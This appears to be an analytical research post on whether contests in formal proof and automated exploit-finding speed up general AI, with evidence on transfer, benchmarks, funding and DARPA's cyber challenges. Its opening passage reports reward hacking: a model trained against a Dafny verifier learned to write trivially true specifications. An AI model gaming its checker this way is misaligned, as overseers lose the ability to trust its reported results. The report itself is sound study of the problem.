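These defences protect a given statement but don't help if the statement is wrong. The danger is most obvious when the model writes the statement itself. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for writing Dafny specifications that the verifier found consistent with existing code. It learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true. The fix was to have the verifier also check, by logical implication, whether one specification is stronger than another.

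People write weak specifications too, as the sorting contest showed. Miranda thinks a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, presumably because it looks like a guarantee. Such a proof also does harm in training, because every round rewards the model for the useless program. A training set with as many weak specifications as Bursuc and colleagues found in their sample would reward the wrong behaviour quite often, and the checker would report no errors.

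Ganguly and colleagues' system catches some bad statements because it tries to prove either the statement or its negation. It refutes a false claim, such as a bound that is off by one. But a weak claim is true, so the system proves it. Somebody has to notice that the claim leaves out what the user cares about, and Miranda thinks this task may have to stay with people. It is at least much shorter than reading the proof. For example, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, but the statement fits on one line.

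The reliability of this reward matters to the dispute over spillover. Developers can train against a checker for a long time before the model finds a way to cheat, which makes the resulting proofs more trustworthy but also makes this training an attractive use of computing power.

### From checked mathematics to other skills

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful controlled experiment on transfer, though it used mathematics problems without formal proofs. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. Others were fine-tuned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The researchers then tested all the copies on mathematics and on subjects that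 the training had not covered. The table gives scores in per cent, and the fine-tuned copy it shows is the one that imitated the larger model's long "thinking" solutions.

| Test | Skill | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
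| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The programming scores are the most relevant to critics of verification challenges. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised them by about eleven points, while fine-tuning on the same problems lowered them by about eight. Both methods improved competition mathematics scores by similar amounts, so those scores alone would not have shown the difference.

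Huan and colleagues also compared the trained models' internal representations and word choices with those of the original model. Reinforcement learning had changed both much less than fine-tuning had. On mathematics problems, it mostly shifted connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning shifted many words that had little to do with the task. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthened general habits of argument, though a word count can't establish it.

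Some of the gains may be less impressive than they look, because a raw base model often fails to answer in the form a test expects. That could partly explain the base model's planning score of 10.7%, and almost any kind of training might then have raised it. The controlled experiment also covered only one model of modest size. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast between the training methods across more than 20 other open models, but those models differed in many other ways.

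This result doesn't automatically extend to formal proofs, because the experiment rewarded right answers in ordinary language, while a prover has to produce Lean code. Much of a prover's skill is knowledge of Lean's libraries and syntax, which is useless for medical questions. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can also reason before it writes a proof. In this mode, the largest version writes about 6,750 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 760 when it writes the proof straight away. Most of the text that the reward reinforces is therefore preparatory reasoning, much of it in plain language. The reasoning also helps with the proofs. With 32 attempts per problem on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, the model solved 82.4% with the reasoning and 73.8% without it.

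So transfer from formal proof to informal reasoning is plausible, at least for provers that write out their reasoning in words first. Ren and colleagues did not test for it, since all their experiments were in mathematics. They did compare the two kinds of reasoning on 15 problems from a recent school competition. DeepSeek-V3 found 8 of the answers in plain language, while the prover was given the answers and proved 6. This shows that formal ability is catching up with informal ability, but it doesn't show whether the prover had improved at informal problems.

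The closest result for programming comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained an agent on SWE-Proof, a set of tasks built from real issues in widely used Python projects. Each task pairs an issue with a small formal model of the repaired code's intended behaviour. When the agent also had to submit a patch for the project itself, the share of held-out issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. A patch counted as working if it passed the projects' own withheld tests, so the result measures ordinary programming ability.

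The thirteen-point rise may not be due to better programming alone. The agent was tested on the same kind of task it had trained on, and the held-out set included familiar projects as well as new ones, so practice could explain part of the rise. A formal model of the repair may also help an agent write the repair, as a good plan would. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that verifier training has no effect on ordinary coding.

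The same models improved on three sets of verification tasks excluded from their training. One set consists of Rust programs in Verus, although the training included neither Rust nor Verus. Skill at program proofs evidently carries over between verification languages, so the models learned more than Dafny's quirks.

If fine-tuning transfers less than reinforcement learning, it matters whether a contest publishes proofs or problems. Open problems with a checker are suited to reinforcement learning, so on this evidence they are more useful for building a general model than finished proofs, even though they come without solutions. Finished proofs are suited to fine-tuning by imitation, which made programming performance worse in Huan and colleagues' experiment. But publishing only the proofs would be a weak safeguard, because a developer could extract the statements and use them as problems.

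### Mathematical proofs and software proofs

Several companies that build AI mathematicians expect verified software to follow from their work. Their expectation has a theoretical basis in the correspondence between proofs and programs, which languages such as Lean rely on. Some researchers who want AI to write secure software doubt that this connection will be enough in practice. They point out that a typical theorem is short and rests on a few standard definitions, while its proof may need a rare idea from a distant field. Proofs about software mostly use elementary steps, such as an induction over a data structure, but the statement being proved includes a formal description of a whole codebase.

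Proving mathematical theorems also differs from verifying programs because a mathematician using Lean can draw on Mathlib, a huge collection of formal definitions and theorems, whereas nearly every theorem about a program is new. Programmers also change a specification many times while building a product, and they need a new proof quickly and cheaply after each change. A theorem about packing spheres needs a proof only once, and people can wait weeks for it.

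*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 open software-verification projects in Lean, including compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. The average theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project, while the problems in PutnamBench, a Lean collection from an undergraduate mathematics competition, have no such dependencies.

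Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialised in proving mathematics in Lean, proved only 5.2% of these theorems when it had the whole project as context. General models did better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proved 34.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 23.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 10.8%. These were the leading general models of late 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because Xin and colleagues let the general models repair each failed attempt up to three times using error messages, but ran Goedel-Prover-V2 with its own internal feedback loop. They list unfamiliar abstractions, long chains of definitions, the change of subject and the limited number of attempts as possible reasons why Goedel-Prover-V2 failed. Size may matter too, since Goedel-Prover-V2 has 32 billion parameters and the general models are presumably much larger.

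Even when the researchers gave Gemini exactly the material that the known proof used, its success rate rose only to 41.0%, so finding the right lemmas was not the main obstacle. The depth of a theorem's definitions mattered more. With the same help, Gemini proved 38.0% of the theorems whose definitions were stacked one to three layers deep, and 21.1% of those with seven or more.

The results only partly support the claim that the steps are simple. Xin and colleagues compared Gemini's successful proofs on VeriSoftBench with those on VERINA, a set of small verified programs. A single call to Lean's automation was enough for 13% of the VERINA proofs but none of the VeriSoftBench proofs, 71% of which split into cases or used induction. An expert may find such steps elementary, but a model has to get many of them right in sequence.

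The researchers who make this argument also give a counterexample. The company Math Inc completed a formal proof about sphere packing that ran to hundreds of thousands of lines. A project of that size must have involved many of the problems with context and organisation that are supposedly specific to software. The statement being proved stayed short and never changed, though, so the example weakens the point about size but not the point about changing specifications.

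If skill at mathematical proofs carries over poorly to software, a mathematics contest is less likely to speed up general programming, but also less likely to produce the secure software that would justify funding it. A contest in software proofs has a stronger case for safety funding, but its training signal is much closer to ordinary coding.

### General models and specialised provers

There is now little doubt about transfer in the other direction, from general ability to formal proof. The vericoding benchmark was already evidence of it, because the models tested were general ones. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk presenting vericoding as a route to controllable AI, Tegmark (2025) quoted the benchmark's combined success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The best single model reached only 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9% respectively. Tegmark also reported that success at verifying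 existing Dafny code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, but this compares one model's score with the combined score of all the models.

Lean came last in that benchmark even though AI had done well at mathematics in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues thought this was probably because models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics and had seen little code verification. They also let the models see the state of the proof only five times, while a person working in Lean sees it all the time.

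Both handicaps have shrunk since. Ganguly and colleagues built a system called EasyProver around Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, without training it further. The model splits a proof into parts and assigns them to copies of itself, each with its own workspace and constant access to Lean. It used more than 300 copies for the hardest proofs. In October 2026 they reported that EasyProver had proved 669 of 672 problems in PutnamBench and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements in NTP4VC, a suite drawn from industrial software verification.

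DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialist prover, had solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems in April 2025. The two systems used vastly different amounts of computing power, and the older Putnam problems have been public for decades, so a model may have seen solutions in training. The 2026 Olympiad problems are a better guide because they were new.

EasyProver also resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA. In the vericoding benchmark a year earlier, nine models together had solved 25.4% of the VERINA tasks in Lean. Those models had to write the program as well as the proof, whereas EasyProver had a fixed statement to prove or refute, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Still, small verified programs are clearly no longer a hard test.

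The same team therefore made a harder benchmark. They had an AI write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated them into Lean automatically, and had another AI write claims about the translated programs. The proofs must handle details that textbook mathematics ignores, such as integers that overflow and array positions that may not exist. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 claims, with half an hour for each. Some of the rest may be false, because the team deliberately asked for some false claims. The team suggests using these tasks as rewards for reinforcement learning, and more computing power can produce more of them without expert help.

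A specialised system can still slightly outperform a general model. Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, solved 69% of a 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 65% under the same conditions. Some of that lead may come from Aristotle's search procedure and its access to a compiled project. Ma and colleagues also show that a small model can gain a lot from specialised training, which matters to anyone who can't afford to run hundreds of copies of a frontier model.

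Even specialized provers rely on general reasoning. In DeepSeek's experiments, a small prover using a general model's plans solved 90.2% of the problems in the validation half of miniF2F, almost as many as the large trained prover. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate model turns plain-language proofs into outlines in Lean. It also raises the question of whether formal proving is still worthwhile, now that language models can write quite rigorous proofs in plain language. Its results narrowed the gap between formal and plain-language proving at undergraduate and graduate level.

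Miranda thinks the trouble becomes more worthwhile as models improve. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Miranda responded that experts will not be able to keep up with such arguments unless a machine checks them.

A prize for the best specialised prover may well therefore go to a general model with good scaffolding, or to a specialist that a general model overtakes within a year. In either case, the trained prover adds little to general capability or to safety, because the general capability came first. But developers can train on the contest's collection of well-made problems with reliable checking long after the winning model is obsolete.

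Supporters also have some reason to be uneasy about this. Tegmark's plan is to let powerful networks discover new algorithms and then write out what they have learned as verified code, so that nobody has to deploy the networks themselves. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can write out a larger share of what they have learned, but he offered no test of this. If he is right, the plan works best with the most capable general models, which the plan's critics would like to arrive later.

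### What a clean test would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of formal proof training on general ability. A team could do so by training several copies of one model with the same amount of computing power but different rewards. One copy would get its rewards from a proof checker. A control copy would do the same tasks but get rewards that don't depend on whether its proofs are correct, to measure gains that come merely from practice with long answers. Another copy would get the rewards that AI companies commonly use, for correct answers in mathematics and for code that passes unit tests.

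If G is a copy's score on unrelated tasks after training, the spillover is

S = G(checker) − G(control).

A funder should care at least as much about

D = G(checker) − G(usual rewards).

Suppose, for illustration, that the control copy ends with a general score of 52, the checker copy with 57 and the copy with the usual rewards with 60. Proof training would then have raised the general score by five points, but a developer who switched to it from the usual training would get a model that scores three points lower. Both the critics' claim that proof skill carries over and the supporters' claim that a shift towards proofs slows general progress would be true. A contest that added proof training without replacing any other training would still speed up general progress.

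For testing whether proof training improves general reasoning and coding, a model that has already had extensive reasoning training would be a better starting point than a raw base model. A raw base model has easy gains to make and is less like the systems that people worry about. The initial training data should contain no worked reasoning from a stronger model. DeepSeek's recipe begins with hundreds of such examples, so any general improvement in its prover might come from them rather than from the proof training.

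Ma and colleagues' annotation repair exercise would be a useful training task because the model receives a correct program and writes only the proof. If the model's programming improved after this training, practice at writing code could not be the reason. A parallel run on pure mathematics in Lean would show whether software proofs carry over more than mathematical ones. The final tests should be new enough that no copy of the model has seen them. They should include programming without a formal specification, science questions, and some machine-learning research, since skill at such research is behind the fear of an intelligence explosion.

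Small test sets can't reliably detect a small spillover. The five DafnyBench scores that Ma and colleagues report for writing code and proof are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests a test set of about 62 programs. That is enough to detect a jump of 27 points, but a spillover of three points would be about two programs, a difference chance could easily produce. Detecting it would require many more tasks and several training runs for each copy.

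Huan and colleagues got informative results from a model with 14 billion parameters, so a university group could afford a first version of this experiment. It is less certain that the result would hold for a frontier model, and only the companies that own such models could test this.

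## How much a contest adds to what would happen anyway

A funder who measured the spillover from proof training would still not know whether that training would have happened without a contest. If a contest adds little to what would have happened anyway, it is responsible for only a little of the harm or benefit that people attribute to it.

Suppose a contest produces a strong prover in January, and an AI company would have released an equally good one in April. The contest has made such a prover available three months earlier. Defenders can use those months to verify more software, but any risks from the prover also begin three months earlier. If the company would also have released its prover in January, the contest has changed little except who paid to develop a strong prover.

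The net effect is roughly

b × m − h × n,

where b is the benefit per month of having something useful early, m is the number of months by which the contest brings it forward, and h and n are the same quantities for something harmful. When one prover is the source of both, m equals n, and a shorter lead makes a bad contest matter less without making it good. But a contest leaves several products behind, and their leads can differ. A verified network protocol that nobody else planned to build may arrive five years early, while the prover behind it arrives a month early. A supporter who says that the spillover is coming anyway therefore has to explain why the verified software isn't.

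### ARIA's cancelled call

In June 2025, Dalrymple's team at ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme invited bids for the entire £18 million it had set aside for machine learning. The money would go to one British non-profit, which would adapt frontier AI techniques to the gatekeeper workflow. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on each of their goals, then forecast progress over two years, allowing for general improvement in AI.

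This in effect asks applicants how much they would add to the progress that would happen without them. If off-the-shelf tools prove 20% of a set of theorems today, and general progress would raise that to 60%, a team that promises 70% is offering to add 10 percentage points for its £18 million, although it could truthfully claim a gain of 50 in its final report.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, due on 1 October. Near the deadline, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not fund nobody. The technology officer suggested stopping right away, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple now expected many of the capabilities he had wanted to buy "to come online soon by default". Every frontier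 model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations, so he was relying on a trend across four or five models.

In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, confirmed in the successor to Dalrymple's thesis that the £18 million had moved to tools. She also reported that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which lowered the expected benefit of the original plan. The programme also dropped a second call, for AI controllers in physical systems, which was part of an effort to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chatbot. Dalrymple's former team explained that this effort had relied on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which had proved wrong.

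The replacement also has a spillover risk. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on. He said ARIA would release its toolkit as open source "so frontier AI labs can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this a win-win, because models with better formal skills would make the toolkit more valuable.

ARIA is therefore no longer paying a new team to invent training methods, which weakens one worry about spillover. But it openly accepts that its tools and examples may help train frontier models. Anyone can use the toolkit, whereas the cancelled team would have worked in a secure setting, with precautions against leaks of model weights and algorithmic ideas. How much the toolkit adds to training is uncertain, since AI companies can generate proof tasks automatically, as Ganguly and colleagues did.

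### What companies build without prizes

A year later, Dalrymple's forecast looks right about proofs, because EasyProver did well on industrial software using a general model. Inc. Russia reports that a university team's AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, while a similar job had taken three specialists five months. But both successes are in software, and they don't show that a frontier model can build a trustworthy world model of a power grid, which the gatekeeper workflow also needs.

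Venture capital pays for much of the progress on proofs. Axiom, a Californian start-up founded in March 2025, had about 20 employees when it raised $200 million a year later, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*. Its system learned from mathematical proofs, and the company then reported high scores on a public test of code verification. One of its investors explained the appeal by saying that people who use AI to write code don't know when the code contains a bug. This commercial reason to fund verified coding gets stronger as AI writes more code.

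Axiom has also kept working on mathematics. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how Axiom's AI agents translated the Stacks Project, an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean.

Harmonic also began with mathematics. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that in October 2026 the company extended its prover, Aristotle, to software written in C and to chip designs. Theorem, a smaller company, has concentrated on software. VentureBeat describes its customers as engineers who need guarantees before they merge code changes.

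These companies' work makes it hard to believe that AI would stop learning to write proofs if nobody offered a prize. However, they only partly show what would happen without public or charitable money. One of the developers of Math Inc's system Gauss told Scientific American that it turned a paper on sphere packing in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, with no other input. But Math, Inc. (2026) thanks DARPA's expMath programme for supporting its sphere-packing work, along with collaborators from the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib.

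&Truth, which raised $70 million in October 2026 to check code in any programming language, is building on Lean and other open-source projects. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that the company said the money came from leaders in AI safety as well as venture capital. So even some of the private investment may come from people who share the aims of a safety-minded contest. The companies would probably have progressed more slowly without the grants and the volunteers' libraries, though nobody can say by how much.

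Demand for verified software is less certain than the supply of provers. According to Inc. Russia, large technology companies remain cautious about formal verification because it is slow and expensive. The head of Antithesis, a software-testing company, said his company had spent millions of dollars on verification and that its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. A contest to build another prover would compete with well-funded companies, while one that paid people to write good specifications or get verified components into use would have less competition.

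### Seventeen minutes of capital spending

Contest budgets are tiny next to the AI industry's investment plans. October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft adds up to $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

At a spending rate of $730 billion a year, ARIA's £18 million (about $24 million at $1.33 to the pound) would last 17 minutes. The AI Cyber Challenge's prizes were also in the tens of millions of dollars, and the two sums together would last less than an hour. In October, delayed deliveries led Microsoft to cut its planned spending by $5 billion, about 200 times what ARIA had set aside.

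The money raised by verification start-ups is a better yardstick for a contest than these figures, which make its effect on the pace of AI look tiny. The figures mostly cover data centres and chips that serve every use of AI, and very little of the money has anything to do with proofs. Among the start-ups, Harmonic has raised $295 million in total, &Truth $70 million and Theorem $6 million. Axiom raised $64 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025), and later another $200 million. Business Standard's *Pramaana Labs raises $27 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures* describes a company that turns tax codes and clinical protocols into formal rules. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports $2.2 million for a London company that searches for proofs that software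 obeys its safety rules.

The total is about $664 million, raised over several years. ARIA's £18 million is around 3.6% of that, roughly a thousand times its share of one year's capital spending. The total is a rough guide, because it omits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on proofs internally, and companies don't spend everything they raise at once. Even so, an £18 million grant could make a noticeable difference to formal verification but not to AI as a whole. This supports holding a contest if its effects stay within verification. If proof skill carries over widely, the contest could still affect general AI in a way that the spending figures don't measure.

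### How a benchmark redirects work

A contest can also prompt much more work than it pays for. The K Prize's first round had 616 teams and paid out $50,000. If each team put in two weeks of one person's time, which is only a guess, the total was nearly 24 years of work.

Public benchmarks can attract work without offering a prize. Verdict's *Harmonic raises $75m to advance MSI platform* reports that Harmonic advertised a 90% success rate on the public miniF2F benchmark when it announced its $75 million funding round. Axiom also advertised a perfect score on the Putnam exam, along with its results on code verification. A start-up that needs a good score to show investors has a reason to work on whatever the public benchmark measures, and the benchmark's creator doesn't have to pay for that work.

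These cases suggest but don't prove that benchmarks steer research. Harmonic was already working on mathematics and would have needed some test of it, so miniF2F may have measured the company's progress without changing its direction. A new benchmark probably has more effect where no good test exists. Another collection of small verified programs would add little now that AI systems solve the existing ones, but a public set of careful specifications for firewalls and security protocols could attract work that nobody is doing.

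ARIA is now funding something similar. In late 2026, Dalrymple's former programme there was inviting teams to build security software fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its key properties and clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team tries to break each system. The specifications could outlast the grants, and AI companies could train on any that the teams publish.

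As with proof training, a benchmark's effect on general AI depends on whether the work it redirects replaces ordinary coding research or adds to it.

### "It would happen anyway" as an excuse

Suppose ten funders each pay for the same prover, when one payment would have been enough. The prover would have existed without any one funder's money, so each funder's counterfactual contribution is zero. But it would not exist if all ten had refused. The excuse that the prover would have been built anyway is therefore sound for a single funder that can't influence the others, but it fails for the group and is weaker for any funder that could have persuaded the rest to hold back. ARIA could not plausibly have talked the largest AI companies out of improving their models, but a few charitable funders who all know one another could agree on what not to fund.

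A contest that will probably make no difference can still matter in expectation. Suppose an AI company will set up a proof team once 1,000 good training tasks are public, and a contest publishes 100. If the number of tasks published by others is equally likely to be anything up to 1,000, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the total reaches 1,000 only because of the contest, which would then have caused the whole team to be set up. The contest's expected effect is therefore about a tenth of a team.

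The excuse that the prover is coming anyway also undermines the reason for paying for it, because the funder gains little. ARIA drew that conclusion when it stopped its call. A funder who makes the same forecast and goes ahead needs another reason, which might be that the default version would be worse. ARIA would have put its machine-learning work in a non-profit with strict security, whereas the default version comes from companies under commercial pressure. Paying for a more careful version may still be worthwhile, although the companies' version would exist too.

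Funders that succeed in choosing projects that would not happen without them have the weakest grounds for saying that the resulting AI capabilities would have arisen anyway. ARIA wants its programmes to pursue things that are unlikely to happen without it. The AI for Math Fund, which had grown to $18 million by October 2025, likewise looks for work that is less likely under business as usual, according to EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025). Its examples include larger and better datasets for training AI models. If one of those datasets would not have existed without the fund, neither would the improvement in any model that needed it, so the fund is responsible for that improvement as well as for the dataset.

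Organisers can consistently claim credit for a contest's benefits without taking blame for spreading dangerous capabilities if they show that the two come from different products. For example, a team might use an off-the-shelf model to verify a firewall that nobody else was going to verify. The contest would then be responsible for the verified firewall but not for the model. Organisers could check this by running the best general models on the contest's tasks on the day it closes. If those models do as well as the winner, the contest probably did little to advance automated proving, and its value lies in the software and specifications it produced.

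## Whether exploit-finding contests help attackers

In an exploit-finding contest, the useful product and the dangerous one are hard to separate, because they are often the same file.

Most of the public evidence comes from two DARPA contests, whose finals were in 2016 and 2025. Both paid teams to build cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws without human help.

### Why organisers ask for a demonstration

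Anyone can claim that a program contains a flaw, but an expert may need hours to check the claim. Language models have made such claims much easier to produce. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. A contest that paid for plausible reports would also attract large numbers of unconfirmed ones.

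Organisers therefore ask for a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing. If the reported bug is a false alarm, the input won't have that effect. The input also helps with repair, since a patch should at least stop it from causing the crash.

An input that triggers a flaw is useful to an attacker for much the same reasons as it is to the judge. It shows that the flaw is real, and it saves the attacker the search. But many crashes do nothing worse than stop the program, and turning one into control over somebody's computer can take far more work or prove impossible. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, his slides for the 2025 prize ceremony, Carney borrowed a line from the magician Teller to say that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug on which someone has spent more time than anyone would reasonably expect. Automated systems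 lower the cost of spending that much time on a bug.

How much of an attack entrants must build depends on what evidence the contest rules require. Requiring a crash rules out false alarms nearly as well as requiring a full break-in, and leaves more of the attacker's work undone. Bounties for faults in proof checkers pose a similar problem, because a trick that makes a checker accept a false proof could get unsafe code certified until the checker is fixed.

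### The Cyber Grand Challenge and its winner

The earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended with a final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven teams competed for nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the later contest, describes the 2016 format as attack and defence, in which the systems wrote exploits to use against their opponents and patches to protect themselves.

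The organisers used custom programs on a special operating system. According to student slides from Tufts University, this operating system allowed programs to make only seven kinds of request, while an ordinary one allows hundreds. An exploit that scored in the final was therefore useless against real software, but the competing system that wrote it could be adapted to other software.

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a start-up from Carnegie Mellon University. The university's *CMU Spinoff Wins $2 Million in Cyber Attack Challenge* describes a system that scans software for bugs, generates exploits and fixes the flaws. DARPA (2016) reported that Mayhem was the first machine invited to the hacking tournament for human teams at the DEF CON conference. Mayhem came last there, although according to the Tufts slides it was ahead of some human teams at times.

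The Pentagon then began using Mayhem. *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* (Bing, 2017) reported a seven-figure contract a year after the final. In 2020 ForAllSecure won a five-year, $45 million contract to test the software in American weapon systems. Users include an Air Force test group and cyberspace operations squadron, as well as parts of the Navy and the Army (C4ISRNET, 2020). The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security, and Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, bought it in November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

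ForAllSecure's chief executive, David Brumley, said after the contest that he wanted to find exploitable bugs so people could fix them before attackers used them, and these contracts fit that aim. But a system that generates exploits will do so for any program its owner supplies. The outcome was fairly safe because one company controlled Mayhem and sold it to customers testing their own software. That arrangement also left most programmers without the tool, and DARPA ran its next contest differently.

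### How the AI Cyber Challenge paid for repair

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H, organisers planted flaws in copies of existing open-source projects written in C and Java. They modelled most of these flaws on past ones. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second.

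Finalists could earn points for several kinds of work on each flaw. A demonstration was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Judging correctly whether an automated bug report was true earned up to 1 point. There was also a bonus for linking findings that concerned the same flaw, which for a demonstration and its patch came to half their combined score. The value of the first three fell with time. Zhang and colleagues give the factor as

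t = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

so an immediate entry earned full marks and a last-minute one earned half.

A system that immediately demonstrated a flaw and did nothing more scored 2 points. If it also patched the flaw immediately and linked the two findings, it scored 2 + 6 + 4 = 12. A system that could only attack could therefore earn only about a sixth of the points. The finalist 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws in the final, but a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches left it with almost no points for repairs, and it finished sixth.

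The rules also penalised inaccurate entries. If r is the share of a team's entries on a challenge that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its score for that challenge by

M = 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

The penalty for incorrect entries was lenient. A team that was wrong half the time kept about 94% of its points, and volunteer maintainers would want a stricter penalty than that. Even so, it moved Theori, with only 44% of its entries correct, from second place to third.

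Demonstrations were also used to score patches. A patch had to withstand the organisers' demonstrations of the flaw and every demonstration of it that any team had submitted. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could therefore use its demonstrations to defeat rivals' patches and lower their accuracy. This makes for better patches, but teams could still gain by attacking someone else's repair.

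The points influenced how teams spent their time, but a finished system still had to find flaws, because it could not repair a flaw it had not found.

### What the systems found

Reports of the final give two sets of percentages because DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. Carney's slides give the results out of 70, with 54 flaws found (77%) and 43 patched (61%), and CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated those percentages. The table uses the corrected total, from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and Carney's figures for the semifinal.

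| Result | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The systems had clearly improved, but the two rounds used different projects and budgets, and commercial language models got better in the year between them.

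The real flaws matter more to an attacker than the planted ones, because the planted ones exist only in the organisers' copies of the software. Of the 18 real flaws, 12 were in Java programs and six in C programs. The systems produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. The maintainers of one C project found and fixed their flaw at the same time, but the contest exposed the other five C flaws without producing a fix, so even a contest that rewards patching can leave its organisers with knowledge of unpatched flaws.

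DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they were, because Carney's slides define a successful task as any demonstration, patch, report assessment or bundle, so one flaw could count several times, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models during the final, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw found. One team, Trail of Bits, found 28 flaws and patched 19 of them with a budget that Zhang and colleagues put at $39,600, or roughly $1,400 per flaw found. These figures leave out the cost of building the systems, which somebody who downloads one doesn't have to pay.

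### What drove the scores

The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the contest database and the source code of all seven systems, attribute most of that lead to reliability. The final ran for almost six days, and teams could not touch their systems during that time. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then stopped working, while Team Atlanta's kept running and scoring.

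To measure how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried standard tools on them under laboratory conditions. An ordinary fuzzer, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on a model from early 2025, produced valid patches for 33 when the researchers supplied the demonstrations, at a cost of about $120 in model fees. They conclude that a system that reliably applied only such basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

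The finalists also found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this gain, partly because other techniques don't seem to explain it. Nearly all of the teams improved on the fuzzer's results, but only a few had added advanced techniques that didn't involve a language model, and one successful team had added little except language models. Nobody ran the same system with its models switched off, so the size of the models' contribution is an estimate.

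The teams used almost entirely commercial models. Only Team Atlanta used an open model that it had trained further for the task, and it also used commercial models. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 70% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of the $50,000 in model credits available to them, so a larger allowance would probably not have helped them much.

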